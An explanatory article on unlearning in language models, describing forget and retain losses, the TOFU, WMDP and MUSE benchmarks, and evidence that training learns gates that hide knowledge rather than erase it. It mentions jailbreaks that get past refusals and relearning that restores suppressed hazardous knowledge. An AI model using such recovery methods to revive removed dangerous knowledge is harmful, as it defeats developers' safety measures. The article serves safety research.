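# How retain-set training pushes language model unlearning toward blocking output on the forgotten topic

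## Unlearning with a forget set and a retain set

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. For a large language model, that knowledge might be one person's biography, the text of a novel, or laboratory methods that would help someone build a biological weapon. Most methods briefly continue the model's training on two collections of text. The forget set holds examples of the knowledge the model should lose, and the retain set holds examples on which its behaviour should stay the same. Training can meet both goals by removing the knowledge, or by leaving it in the model and blocking its output whenever the topic comes up.

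Cauwenberghs and Poggio studied unlearning as early as 2000, under the name "decremental learning", for support vector machines, a simple kind of classifier. The work gained a legal motive in 2018, when Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation began to give people a right to have companies erase their personal data. Machine learning researchers often take the article to cover models trained on that data, though Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, note that lawyers and researchers still dispute this reading. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) adds copyright and safety to privacy as reasons for the work. For safety, developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can get around a refusal with a carefully built prompt, known as a jailbreak. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024),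 in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that a model without the hazardous knowledge would be safer even after a successful jailbreak, because it would have nothing useful to reveal.

The direct way to remove a text's influence from a model is to delete the text from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Researchers call this the gold standard and use it as the target for methods that need less computation. *PURGE* (2026), for example, aims for a model that performs well on the retained data, behaves as if the forget set had never been in training, and takes less computation than retraining. Developers can't delete a document from a trained model as they would from a database, because the weights contain no separate record for each document. Retraining a large model takes enormous computing resources, and thousands of people might ask for deletion at different times. Yuan, Pang and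 colleagues (2024) add in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that it is hard even to find every passage about the target in a massive training corpus. Retraining also guarantees little about outputs. Bogen and colleagues observe that a model that never saw a copyrighted picture of Spider-Man might still produce something like him, because models generalise from the data that remain.

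### The two-part objective

An early survey by Si, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, reduced the task to two requirements. On the forget set, the new model's output should differ clearly from the original's; on the retain set, it should stay close. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, express the pair as a weighted sum for the training process to minimise. With separate symbols for the two losses, it reads:

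$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\alpha_f\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\ell_f(x,y;\theta)\big]+\alpha_r\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\big[\ell_r(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $D_f$ is the forget set and $D_r$ is the retain set. Each example consists of an input $x$ and a target output $y$. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model's behaviour on a forget example gets worse, and the retain loss $\ell_r$ falls as its behaviour on a retain example gets closer to what it should be. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the set, and the positive numbers $\alpha_f$ and $\alpha_r$ set how much each loss counts.

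According to *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026), most unlearning methods share this structure and differ mainly in how they design the two losses. Some also change how they combine the losses. *PURGE* compares the directions in which the two losses would move the weights and, where they conflict, removes the conflicting component from the forget step.

Suppose the forget set includes a question about which genre the invented novelist Carmen Montenegro writes in (historical fiction), and the retain set includes a question about how many novels another invented novelist, Yevgeny Grimkov, has published (nine).

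### Forget losses

Gradient ascent is the simplest forget loss. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct text; *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) proposed simply negating that objective. If $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, the loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

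Each step makes "historical fiction" a less probable answer to the Montenegro question. The Grimkov question isn't part of the calculation, so nothing keeps the model answering it with "nine". The loss also has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) showed in a simple classifier that training pushes about as hard on an example after the model has stopped predicting its answer. In the paper's language model experiments, this training quickly reduced general performance to zero and turned the output to gibberish, which the paper calls catastrophic collapse.

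Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}}=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Now training pushes "historical fiction" down and "nine" up at the same time.

Negative Preference Optimization, or NPO, tames the forget half. Zhang and colleagues derived it from a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and dispreferred answers. They kept only the dispreferred side and put the forget answers there:

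$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original model, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The gradient is that of gradient ascent, with each example multiplied by a weight, $2\pi_\theta^\beta/(\pi_\theta^\beta+\pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta)$. At the start the two models agree and the weight is 1. With $\beta=0.1$, a common choice, the weight is about 0.4 once the answer has become a million times less probable, and about 0.02 once it has become $10^{20}$ times less probable, which is possible for an answer many words long. NPO therefore pushes down the probability of "historical fiction" strongly at first and then more weakly. Like gradient ascent, it does not train on the Grimkov question, and researchers usually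 pair it with a retain loss. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays closer to 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, acts on the model's activations, the vectors that each layer computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). Li and colleagues first tried a version that steered activations along the difference between two prompts, one that addressed the model as a novice in a subject and one that addressed it as an expert. RMU uses a random direction instead. In the notation of Dang and colleagues, slightly simplified:

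$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}=\alpha_f\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\big\|z_\theta(x)-c\,u\big\|^2+\alpha_r\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\big\|z_\theta(x)-z_{\text{ref}}(x)\big\|^2$$

Here $z_\theta(x)$ is the activation at one chosen layer of the model being trained, and $z_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the activation at the same layer of the frozen original. The target for forget-set activations is $cu$, where $u$ is a fixed random unit vector and $c$ sets the target's length. RMU pushes the activation at every token of a virology passage toward this same meaningless vector, while keeping the activations on an encyclopedia passage close to those of the original model.

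Some methods train the model to reply to the Montenegro question with "I don't know" or a similar phrase instead of the forgotten answer, and train it as usual on the Grimkov question.

### Retain losses

The second half of the gradient difference formula is already one of the standard retain losses, cross-entropy on the retain answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}=-\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

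It rewards the model for the answer "nine" and does not specify how the remaining probability should spread over other answers. A stricter choice compares the whole output distribution with that of the original model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

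This keeps both "nine" and "eight" at their old probabilities. (Some papers swap the two distributions.) The third common retain loss is the activation matching in the second half of the RMU formula, which keeps the internal vectors for the Grimkov question unchanged and so indirectly preserves the answer. All three losses average over only the retain set, so they don't include the Montenegro question.

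Retain training covers only a sample of what the model knows, and often a small one. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) let the compute for unlearning grow only with the size of the forget set, so they drew one retain example for each forget example. In their largest task, each pass used 400 of the 3,600 available retain examples.

### The benchmarks and their retain data

Most of the experiments on this subject use a few public datasets.

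| Benchmark | Forget set | Usual retain set |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Questions and answers about 2, 10 or 20 invented authors | Questions and answers about the rest of the 200 authors |
| WMDP | Biology papers; security-related documents from GitHub | WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles |
| MUSE, News | BBC news articles | Other BBC news articles |
| MUSE, Books | The Harry Potter novels | Pages from a Harry Potter fan wiki |

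TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write the biographies, so they could not have been in any model's earlier training data. They train a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget some. They can also train a fresh copy on only the retained authors, which takes less compute than retraining from scratch and serves as a stand-in for it. Their main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a test that compares the probabilities the unlearned model and the stand-in give to true and false answers. A value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between the two models. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed of the field.

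WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. Researchers normally consider the score alongside one on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many academic subjects. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a typical result for RMU. On a model with seven billion weights, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 67.5% to 30.9%, and accuracy on MMLU fell from 59.6% to 56.9%.

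Li and colleagues had collected retain sets of harmless biology and computing texts, but they chose WikiText instead. Their method worked better when the retain data differed in kind from the forget data, and they worried that similar texts would teach the model the hazardous material again. Most later work has kept this arrangement. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, uses no neighbour data (retain examples close to the forget set in topic, wording or form) for WMDP. TOFU's retain set, by contrast, consists entirely of neighbour data, since every example in it is a question about an invented author.

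*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from real text, with one part for news and one for novels. The retained news articles have the same form as the forgotten ones but report other events. For the novels, the retain set is made up of fan-wiki pages, which cover the same subject in different prose. Like TOFU, MUSE comes with a reference model trained without the forget set.

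### Removal, suppression and gates

Bogen and colleagues separate two goals that are often both called "unlearning": removing the effect of training data from a model, and keeping certain content out of its output. The same distinction applies to knowledge. Removal means that the knowledge is no longer in the weights in a usable form, while suppression means that it is still there but does not reach the output.

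A hotel manager tells a receptionist to keep a famous guest's room number secret. If the receptionist forgets the number, no question can bring it out, and this is removal. If the receptionist remembers it but changes the subject whenever a caller mentions the guest's name, this is suppression. The habit of listening for the name and changing the subject is a gate. In a language model, a gate is a learned mechanism that detects inputs on the forgotten topic and blocks or corrupts the output only on those inputs. The feature that triggers the gate, here the guest's name, is its cue. This receptionist will turn away a caller who wants a different guest of the same name, and may well reveal the famous guest's room number to a florist who asks which room ordered the white roses without naming the guest.

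### Ignorance and gibberish

A retrained model, which never learned the forgotten facts, often invents answers to questions about them instead of declining to answer. Yuan and colleagues put TOFU's forget questions to a model that had learned about only the retained authors. Asked what the parents of one unfamiliar author did, it replied fluently that the father was a makeup artist and the mother a research scientist. In the dataset, the father is a civil engineer and the mother is unemployed. GPT-4o labelled 74% of the retrained model's answers to the forget questions as hallucinations, meaning plausible but false. Yuan and colleagues doubt that developers should aim for this behavior, since readers may believe and spread an invented biography. They instead train toward maximum uncertainty about the next word.

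Unlearned models often fail in ways that a model that simply lacked the knowledge would not. Maini and colleagues show one that starts a sentence about an author's career and then keeps repeating "running". In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model trained with gradient ascent and a retain loss correctly places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and then repeats "work work work". *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) measured word overlap with the true answers to TOFU's forget questions and found that the usual methods scored far below a retrained model, which suggests that their answers were mostly nonsense. NPO with a retain loss does better. Zhang and colleagues report that it gives fluent answers that follow the usual template but contain the wrong facts. When they tried to make the model forget 10% of the authors, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that passed the forget-quality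 test while largely preserving the model's other abilities.

Lee and colleagues measured the same gap on the BBC articles, again by word overlap, on a scale from 0 to 100. The retrained model scored 55.0 on questions about the retained articles and 33.1 on questions about the forgotten ones, presumably well above zero because a sensible guess shares words with the correct answer. Gradient ascent and NPO without a retain loss scored 0.0 on both. Adding cross-entropy on the retain set to NPO raised its score to 40.5 on the retained articles, but also to 54.6 on the forgotten ones, not far below the original model's 63.9. Although this model still answered many questions about the forgotten articles, it could hardly reproduce their text. When Lee and colleagues gave it the opening of a forgotten article to continue, its overlap with the real text was only 1.2, against 20.8 for the retrained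 model.

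## Why the two losses together reward selective blocking

The forget loss and the retain loss depend on what the model computes for the examples in the two sets, and neither has a term for what the weights store. A model that keeps the knowledge but blocks its output on the forget set can therefore reach the same losses as a model without the knowledge. The blocking model can reach lower losses where the retained answers also draw on that knowledge.

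### The losses of a gated model

Take the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with all its knowledge, and some blocked output $b$, such as gibberish or "I don't know". A gate $g(x)$, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input, mixes the two:

$$\pi_g(y\mid x)=(1-g(x))\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+g(x)\,b(y\mid x)$$

A transformer has no separate switch of this kind, but the formula makes the losses easy to work out. Suppose $g$ is 1 on the question about Carmen Montenegro's genre and 0 on the question about Yevgeny Grimkov's novels. The model then gives the blocked output on the first question, with a very low probability for "historical fiction", and its original answer, "nine", on the second.

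If $g$ is 0 on the whole retain set, the model's output there is unchanged. The KL retain loss is then zero, the lowest value it can take. Cross-entropy keeps its old value, which is close to the minimum if the model already predicted the retain answers well. A slightly imperfect gate adds little KL loss. If $g$ is 0.01 on a retain example, the KL loss on that example is at most a hundredth of its value under full blocking.

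On the forget set, the loss depends on how improbable $b$ makes the forgotten answer. With $\beta=0.1$, the NPO loss starts at 13.9 and cannot fall below zero. If $b$ lowers the answer's probability by a factor of $10^{20}$, the gated model's loss is about 0.2. To reach this loss, $g$ must be almost exactly 1, because at $g=0.99$ the answer keeps at least 1% of its old probability and the NPO loss stays above 9.7. Under gradient ascent, the gated model's loss can go as low as $b$ allows.

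For RMU the result is exact. Let the gate act on the activations at the chosen layer, so that $z_g(x)=(1-g(x))\,z_{\text{ref}}(x)+g(x)\,c\,u$. The two squared distances in the RMU loss become

$$\|z_g-cu\|^2=(1-g)^2\,\|z_{\text{ref}}-cu\|^2,\qquad \|z_g-z_{\text{ref}}\|^2=g^2\,\|z_{\text{ref}}-cu\|^2$$

The left-hand term applies to the forget set and is zero when $g=1$, while the right-hand term applies to the retain set and is zero when $g=0$. A perfect gate makes both terms zero, so it is a global minimum of the RMU objective.

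None of these values depends on whether the weights still hold the forgotten facts. If a gate already blocks the output, erasing the facts as well would not lower the forget loss further. The gated model would also get a perfect score on a benchmark that tests only the same two behaviours.

### What removal costs

Removing knowledge and blocking its output can both reach a low forget loss, so any difference between them has to come from the retain loss. Removal raises the retain loss when retained answers use the same features as forgotten ones. For example, a question about how to make a virus more infectious and one about how a vaccine works may both draw on the model's knowledge of how viruses enter cells. Deleting that knowledge damages both answers, while blocking output only on the first question leaves the vaccine answer intact.

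Let $q$ be the share of retain inputs that use the deleted feature, and $d$ the average rise in loss on those inputs. Let $r$ be the gate's false-alarm rate on the retain set, and $c$ the average cost of a false alarm. The retain loss then rises by

$$\Delta_{\text{removal}}=q\,d,\qquad \Delta_{\text{gate}}=r\,c$$

and the gate is cheaper as long as $r<qd/c$.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of retain inputs use the feature and that deleting it raises the loss on each by 0.5 nats, which cuts the probability of the correct answer by about 40%. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.) Removal then adds 0.05 nats to the average retain loss. Suppose also that the gate wrongly blocks 1% of retain inputs and that this raises the loss on each by 2 nats, which cuts the probability of the correct answer by about 86%. The gate then adds 0.02 nats. The gate would add as much as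 removal if it wrongly blocked 2.5% of retain inputs (0.05/2).

A larger retain weight $\alpha_r$ would not favor removal over blocking, because it multiplies the retain loss from both. But if the block were harsher, so that each false alarm added 20 nats of loss instead of 2, the break-even false-alarm rate would fall to 0.25%, and only a very precise gate would beat removal.

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, put a lower bound on the cost of forgetting. They study models that take both images and text. Let $\gamma$ be the amount by which a score for the target knowledge has to fall. For knowledge from pretraining, the score for other knowledge then drops by at least

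$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

The proof makes three assumptions about weights near the original ones. The target score changes by at most $K$ per unit of movement in the weights, so forgetting requires a movement of at least $\gamma/K$. The original model is nearly optimal on the other knowledge, so a small movement can improve the score on that knowledge at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_0$. Every movement also carries a penalty on the other knowledge that grows at least as fast as the square of the movement's length, at a rate set by $\mu$. The bound is positive when $\varepsilon_0$ is smaller than $\mu\gamma/2K$.

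Chew and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about the penalty is strong. It implies that no nearby change to the weights leaves every retained answer unchanged, which rules out a perfect gate there. Since the target score measures outputs, the bound covers suppression as well as removal. The bound therefore gives a reason to expect forgetting to increase the penalty, but it does not show that removal increases it more than a gate does.

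Chew and colleagues point out that knowledge a model gained in a later round of fine-tuning can be removed simply by going back to the weights from before that round. In their experiments with NPO, fine-tuned knowledge of invented people and landmarks collapsed within the first pass over the data, while pretrained knowledge of real ones faded much more slowly. This affects how to interpret results on TOFU, where all the authors are invented. But going back to the earlier weights wouldn't work on TOFU, because the model learned about the retained authors in the same round and would lose that knowledge too.

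### How the retain data change the comparison

The break-even rate depends on the retain set, since both $q$ and $r$ are averages over it. When the retain set is far from the forgotten topic, as WikiText is in the usual WMDP setup, few of its passages use knowledge of dangerous virology, so $q$ is close to zero. Few of them look like virology papers either, so even a crude gate has almost no false alarms on them. Both solutions then barely raise the retain loss, and the objective doesn't favor either one.

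Retain data that are far from the forgotten topic also leave many inputs that neither loss covers. A gate that blocked every question containing the word "virus" would barely raise the retain loss if the retain set hardly mentioned viruses. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) describes another case that the usual objectives do not cover, in which a user pastes in a passage containing the forgotten fact and asks a question about it. The penalty on the forgotten answer makes the model less likely to use that answer even when the passage supplies it. The paper adds a third loss term, computed on forget questions together with their supporting passages.

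Retain data close to the forgotten topic can favour the gate over removal. Suppose the retain set contains ordinary microbiology, and the forget set contains papers on making viruses more dangerous. Many retain examples use knowledge that removal would delete, so $q$ rises. If the dangerous papers have distinctive vocabulary, a gate can use it to recognise them and keep $r$ low. The retain loss then penalises removal much more than the gate.

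Retain data that resembles the forget data is not enough by itself to give the gate an advantage. TOFU's retain questions closely resemble its forget questions, but no answer about Grimkov depends on Montenegro's genre, so a model could lose that single fact with almost no effect on its retain answers. Both kinds of question rely on more general abilities, such as connecting a name with a biography, and the gate has an advantage only over forms of removal that damage these shared abilities.

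A gate responds only to features of the input, so the model can't learn a selective gate if those features are equally common in the forget and retain sets. Blocking 90% of forget inputs would then block 90% of retain inputs too. Training would have to leave the forget-set answers intact, damage the retained ones, or change the stored knowledge in a way that separates the two.

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, analyse the extreme case, in which the forget set is drawn at random from the training data. A model retrained without those examples should do about as well on them as on other unseen data. The chance that its accuracy on a forget set of size $m$ differs from its test accuracy by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$, which is about 1.3% for 1,000 examples and a difference of five percentage points. Driving accuracy on the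 forget set toward zero therefore moves the model away from the retrained one.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also study simple logistic regression classifiers trained on data where the forgotten and retained examples share a feature. For a range of forget-set sizes, combining descent on the retain set with ascent on the forget set moves the model in the opposite direction from the retrained model. Every step takes it further away, so stopping early does not help. The proof replaces the logistic loss with a simpler exponential one and assumes that most groups of examples have no features in common, so it does not apply directly to language models.

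### Conflict between forget and retain gradients

Several papers examine individual training steps rather than finished models, looking at how the forget gradient and the retain gradient would change the same weights differently. *GRU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tracked the angle between these two gradients while a model unlearned 5% of TOFU's authors. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, the gradients became increasingly opposed, and the loss on the retain data rose.

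Their remedy is to correct the forget gradient $g_f$ whenever it conflicts with the retain gradient $g_r$, that is, whenever their inner product is negative:

$$\tilde g_f=g_f-\frac{\langle g_f,g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

The corrected gradient is at right angles to $g_r$, so following it should leave the retain loss unchanged. *PURGE* applies the same correction to image classifiers. Its theorem states that a step of size $\eta$ raises the retain loss by at most an amount proportional to $\eta^2$ if $\eta$ is small. Momentum, which carries earlier gradients into later steps, weakens this guarantee, as does an extra term in *PURGE*'s retain gradient that keeps the model close to its original outputs.

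Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, prove a stricter condition. To first order, an update leaves the loss unchanged on every retain example if and only if it is at right angles to all of their individual gradients. They measure angles using the optimizer's rescaling of each weight, which they hold fixed during the step. The result describes very small steps and ignores the curvature of the loss. This limitation matters most at the start of training with a KL retain loss, when the model and its frozen copy still agree, so the retain gradient is exactly zero and the condition permits any update.

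Retain-safe updates do not prevent the model from learning a gate. Suppose a neuron is active on forget inputs and inactive on every retain input. The gradient for a neuron's outgoing weights is proportional to its activity, so this neuron's outgoing weights have zero gradient on retain inputs. The projection therefore lets training change those weights freely, for instance to make the neuron scramble the output. It also lets training delete weights that no retain example uses. It blocks only changes that would affect retained answers, which include deleting features that forgotten and retained answers share.

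#### Weak directions in the combined gradient

Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, look for the conflict within a single weight matrix. They add the forget gradient $G_f$ and the retain gradient $G_r$ and split the sum into its singular directions, a set of perpendicular directions $v_i$, each with a strength $\sigma_i$. For each direction they measure how well the two gradients agree:

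$$a(v_i)=\frac{\langle G_f v_i,\;G_r v_i\rangle}{\|G_f v_i\|\,\|G_r v_i\|}$$

A value of 1 means full agreement, and −1 means direct opposition.

A direction can be weak because neither gradient has much effect along it, or because two strong effects cancel. Bai and colleagues show that when the separate effects are large and their sum is small, the gradients must be opposed. Suppose the forget gradient has strength 1 along some direction, the retain gradient has strength 0.9, and their sum has strength 0.1. Bai and colleagues' bound then puts the agreement between the gradients below −0.99. In a second proposition, they show that if both losses are smooth, a small enough step along a strongly opposed direction improves one loss only by making the other worse.

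Bai and colleagues therefore discard the weak directions and update the model only along the strong ones. They argue that directions of agreement are generally stronger than directions of conflict, but this requires the further assumption that neither gradient is much larger in some of the relevant directions than in others. The method's gains are modest, averaging 0.0125 on TOFU. The propositions apply to one step at a time and hold whether that step helps to build a gate or to erase a fact.

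#### Leverage and the cue

Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, calculate where training with both losses ends up. For linear regression with a squared loss and a penalty on large weights, they derive an exact formula for the difference between the outputs of gradient difference and those of retraining, on any set of inputs $X_a$:

$$X_a\theta_{\text{GD}}-X_a\theta_r^{*}=\frac{\rho}{n}\,K_{af}\Big(I-\frac{\rho}{n}K_{ff}\Big)^{-1}e_f,\qquad K_{af}=X_aH_r^{-1}X_f^{\top}$$

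Here $\theta_r^{*}$ is the retrained model's weights, $e_f$ is that model's errors on the forget inputs $X_f$, $\rho$ is the strength of the forget loss, and $n$ is the number of training examples. The matrix $H_r$ measures how strongly the retain data and the weight penalty constrain each direction in the weights. $K_{ff}$, which Zhao and colleagues call the forget self-leverage, is large when the forget examples are unlike the retain data, and it amplifies the difference everywhere. The retain cross-leverage $K_{rf}$ determines how much of the change carries over to the retain outputs. The formula holds only if $\rho/n$ times the largest eigenvalue of $K_{ff}$ is below 1; otherwise the objective has no single minimum.

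A two-feature example, again with invented numbers, shows how this formula relates to gates. Every input has a shared feature with value 1 and a name feature that is 1 on forget inputs and 0 on retain inputs. With a weight penalty of 0.01 and nearly all the data in the retain set, $H_r$ is about 1.01 for the shared feature and 0.01 for the name feature. The formula divides by these numbers, so gradient difference moves the name feature's weight about a hundred times as far from its retrained value as it moves the shared feature's weight.

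A single step of gradient ascent would change the weight on the shared feature and the weight on the name equally. The retain loss keeps pulling the shared weight back, but it has no effect on the name's weight because the name never appears in the retain data. The knowledge carried by the shared feature therefore survives, and the weight on the name acts as a crude gate that counteracts it wherever the name occurs. If the name feature were as common in the retain data as the shared one, this imbalance would disappear.

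For nonlinear models, Zhao and colleagues approximate the formula near the retrained model. On two image datasets, the output differences they predicted correlated with the real ones at 0.89 to 0.98 on forget inputs and 0.72 to 0.97 on retain inputs. In these tests, they started from the retrained model and gradually added the forget loss. Unlearning in practice starts from the original model, and they show that it can then reach a different solution, where the prediction fails. On TOFU, with a language model of about one billion weights, a simplified version of the leverage scores only modestly predicted which retain examples unlearning would disturb most (rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.49).

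### Which low-loss solution training finds

A gate can have a low loss without being the solution that gradient descent reaches, because many different models have nearly the same loss. When Zhao and colleagues made small networks forget one class of handwritten digits, four methods all ended with a forget loss of about 4.4 and no correct answers on the forgotten digit. Yet the typical distance between the networks' outputs and those of a retrained network varied more than fiftyfold across the methods.

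Combined ascent and descent can leave a model stuck in a worse solution than retraining would reach. In a toy problem, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues give a classifier 14 points in four clusters and ask it to forget two of the four points in one cluster. Retraining without those two points leaves the decision boundary almost where it was, with 11 of the remaining 12 points on the correct side. Under combined ascent and descent, the ascent on the two forgotten points cancels the descent on the two retained points at the same position, so training proceeds as if the cluster did not exist. The boundary moves, leaving only 10 of the 12 points on the correct side. This is a local minimum of the retain loss, so further training on the retained points alone does not bring the boundary back.

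There is evidence that fine-tuning tends to find blocking solutions. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) examined models trained on artificial tasks, where researchers can trace what each model has learned. Fine-tuning rarely changed the underlying abilities. It usually added a small transformation on top of them, which the paper calls a wrapper, and a few more training steps on a related task restored the hidden ability. The paper reports supporting results for language models trained on simple children's stories. One plausible reason is that unlearning runs are short, and adding a block to a model that already recognises the topic requires less change than rewriting everything it knows about that topic.

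Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, tested this more directly on unlearning, mainly using multiple-choice questions about celebrities that the models could answer from pretraining. For each neuron, they multiplied its activity by the effect of a small change in that activity on the probability of the correct answer. The product is positive if the neuron supports the answer and negative if it opposes it. Most of the change after unlearning was stronger opposition, and much of the support remained, whereas removing the knowledge should have weakened the supporting neurons.

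To see what the middle layers encoded, they also converted those layers' activations directly into word probabilities and compared the correct answer with a random wrong one. A model without the knowledge would favour the correct answer about half the time. After gradient difference, the later layers of a three-billion-parameter Llama model favoured it only about 20% of the time. A rate that far below half requires information about which answer is correct.

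Yang and colleagues then kept the two losses of gradient difference and added a penalty on any growth in the opposing influence. On the Llama model, both versions brought accuracy on the forget questions to zero. Accuracy on retained questions was 84.7% with the penalty and 81.0% without it. When the researchers retrained each model on a tenth of the forget questions, accuracy on the others rose to 48.1% without the penalty, but only to 14.8% with it. Resistance to retraining is indirect evidence of removal, but the lower recovery fits the weaker support they measured inside the model.

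This result limits how far damage to retained answers can explain the preference for suppression. If removal always did more of that damage, the penalty should have lowered the retained score, but the score rose slightly. In this experiment, a solution closer to removal was available with no visible drop in the retained score, yet ordinary gradient difference did not reach it. Damage to shared features can make a gate preferable, but gradient descent seems to favour suppression even where that damage is small.

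### Training without a retain loss

Suppression can occur without the retain loss. Yang and colleagues found the same growth of opposing influence after gradient ascent alone. After the Llama model unlearned with gradient ascent was retrained on a tenth of the forget questions, it answered 68.4% of the others correctly, more than with any other unlearning method in the comparison. The forget loss depends only on the output, so a model can satisfy it equally well by hiding an answer or by erasing it.

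Without a retain loss, however, nothing makes the suppression selective. In the gated model, setting $g$ to 1 on every input gives the same forget loss as setting it to 1 on the forget set alone, so the model doesn't have to recognise the topic. Yang and colleagues stopped training as soon as forget accuracy fell to chance, but by then the Llama model's accuracy on retained questions had fallen from 89.2% to 58.4%. With longer training, gradient ascent ends in the general collapse that Zhang and colleagues observed. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) also rely on the retain task to keep a tiny transformer from giving every token the same probability.

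Chew and colleagues provide a clear comparison. They asked a model with seven billion weights to write answers to text questions about real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits, using phrasings that had not appeared in the unlearning data. Word overlap with the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, changed as follows:

| Model | Forgotten subjects | Retained subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.5 | 68.8 |
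| Gradient ascent | 19.3 | 19.5 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 81.5 |

Gradient ascent alone lowered scores on the forgotten and retained subjects by about the same amount. With the retain loss, scores on the forgotten subjects fell to zero, while scores on the retained subjects rose above their original level, presumably because the model got extra training on them. The retain loss therefore made the forgetting selective, but these scores measure only outputs, so they can't distinguish between the model losing the knowledge and blocking it.

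A retain loss does not always prevent collapse. *UNO* (2025) reports an attempt to make an image generator forget how to draw the digit 1. After 49 steps of gradient ascent at a high learning rate, the generator had forgotten every other digit too. The same happened when training combined ascent on the 1s with descent on the other digits.

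## Small models in which the blocking can be traced

When researchers retrain an unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts, others often come back, as happened with the celebrity questions of Yang and colleagues. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger found that this happens even when the retraining facts give no information about the others. Qian and colleagues suggest that ordinary unlearning builds a single mechanism, which they call an inhibitor, that holds back everything in the forget set. Retraining on any part of the set would then disable the inhibitor for the rest. The inhibitor is a gate because it acts only in certain contexts. Qian and colleagues tested the idea on two tiny models before moving to a language model.

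### Retraining on half of the forgotten data

The first model sorts points on a plane into two classes. Points of class 1 form small round clusters, and points of class 0 lie scattered over a square 120 units wide. The classifier covers the square with a 12-by-12 grid of bumps (radial basis functions), each responding most strongly to points near its centre. It multiplies each response by a learned weight and adds up the results plus a constant, which makes 145 weights. Because each bump has a place on the square, Qian and colleagues could draw the weights as a map.

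They split the clusters into three groups, A, B and R. To make the classifier unlearn A and B, they trained it to put those clusters in class 0 while keeping R in class 1. Accuracy on A, measured against the old labels, fell from 1.00 to 0.02. They then restored the old labels for B only and retrained the classifier, and accuracy on A rose to 0.93.

Some of this recovery is probably spillover. The bumps near B also respond to neighbouring points in A, and the score on R, which also counts correct labels for the scattered background, fell from 0.96 to 0.80. Recovery was weaker when the researchers kept the groups in separate regions of the plane instead of mixing their clusters. The classifier also has nowhere else to store the old labels, since unlearning changes the same 145 weights that held them. The experiment is therefore better evidence that one change can cover both groups than that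 knowledge of A survived underneath that change.

The second model is a one-layer transformer with 4,288 weights. It predicts the next token in sequences built from three tokens, a, b and r. After a or b, the next token is r 90% of the time. After r, it is a or b, each 47.5% of the time. Every other transition has a probability of 5%. Task A is to predict what follows a, task B what follows b, and task R what follows r. To make the model unlearn tasks A and B, Qian and colleagues trained it to give all three tokens equal probability after a and after b.

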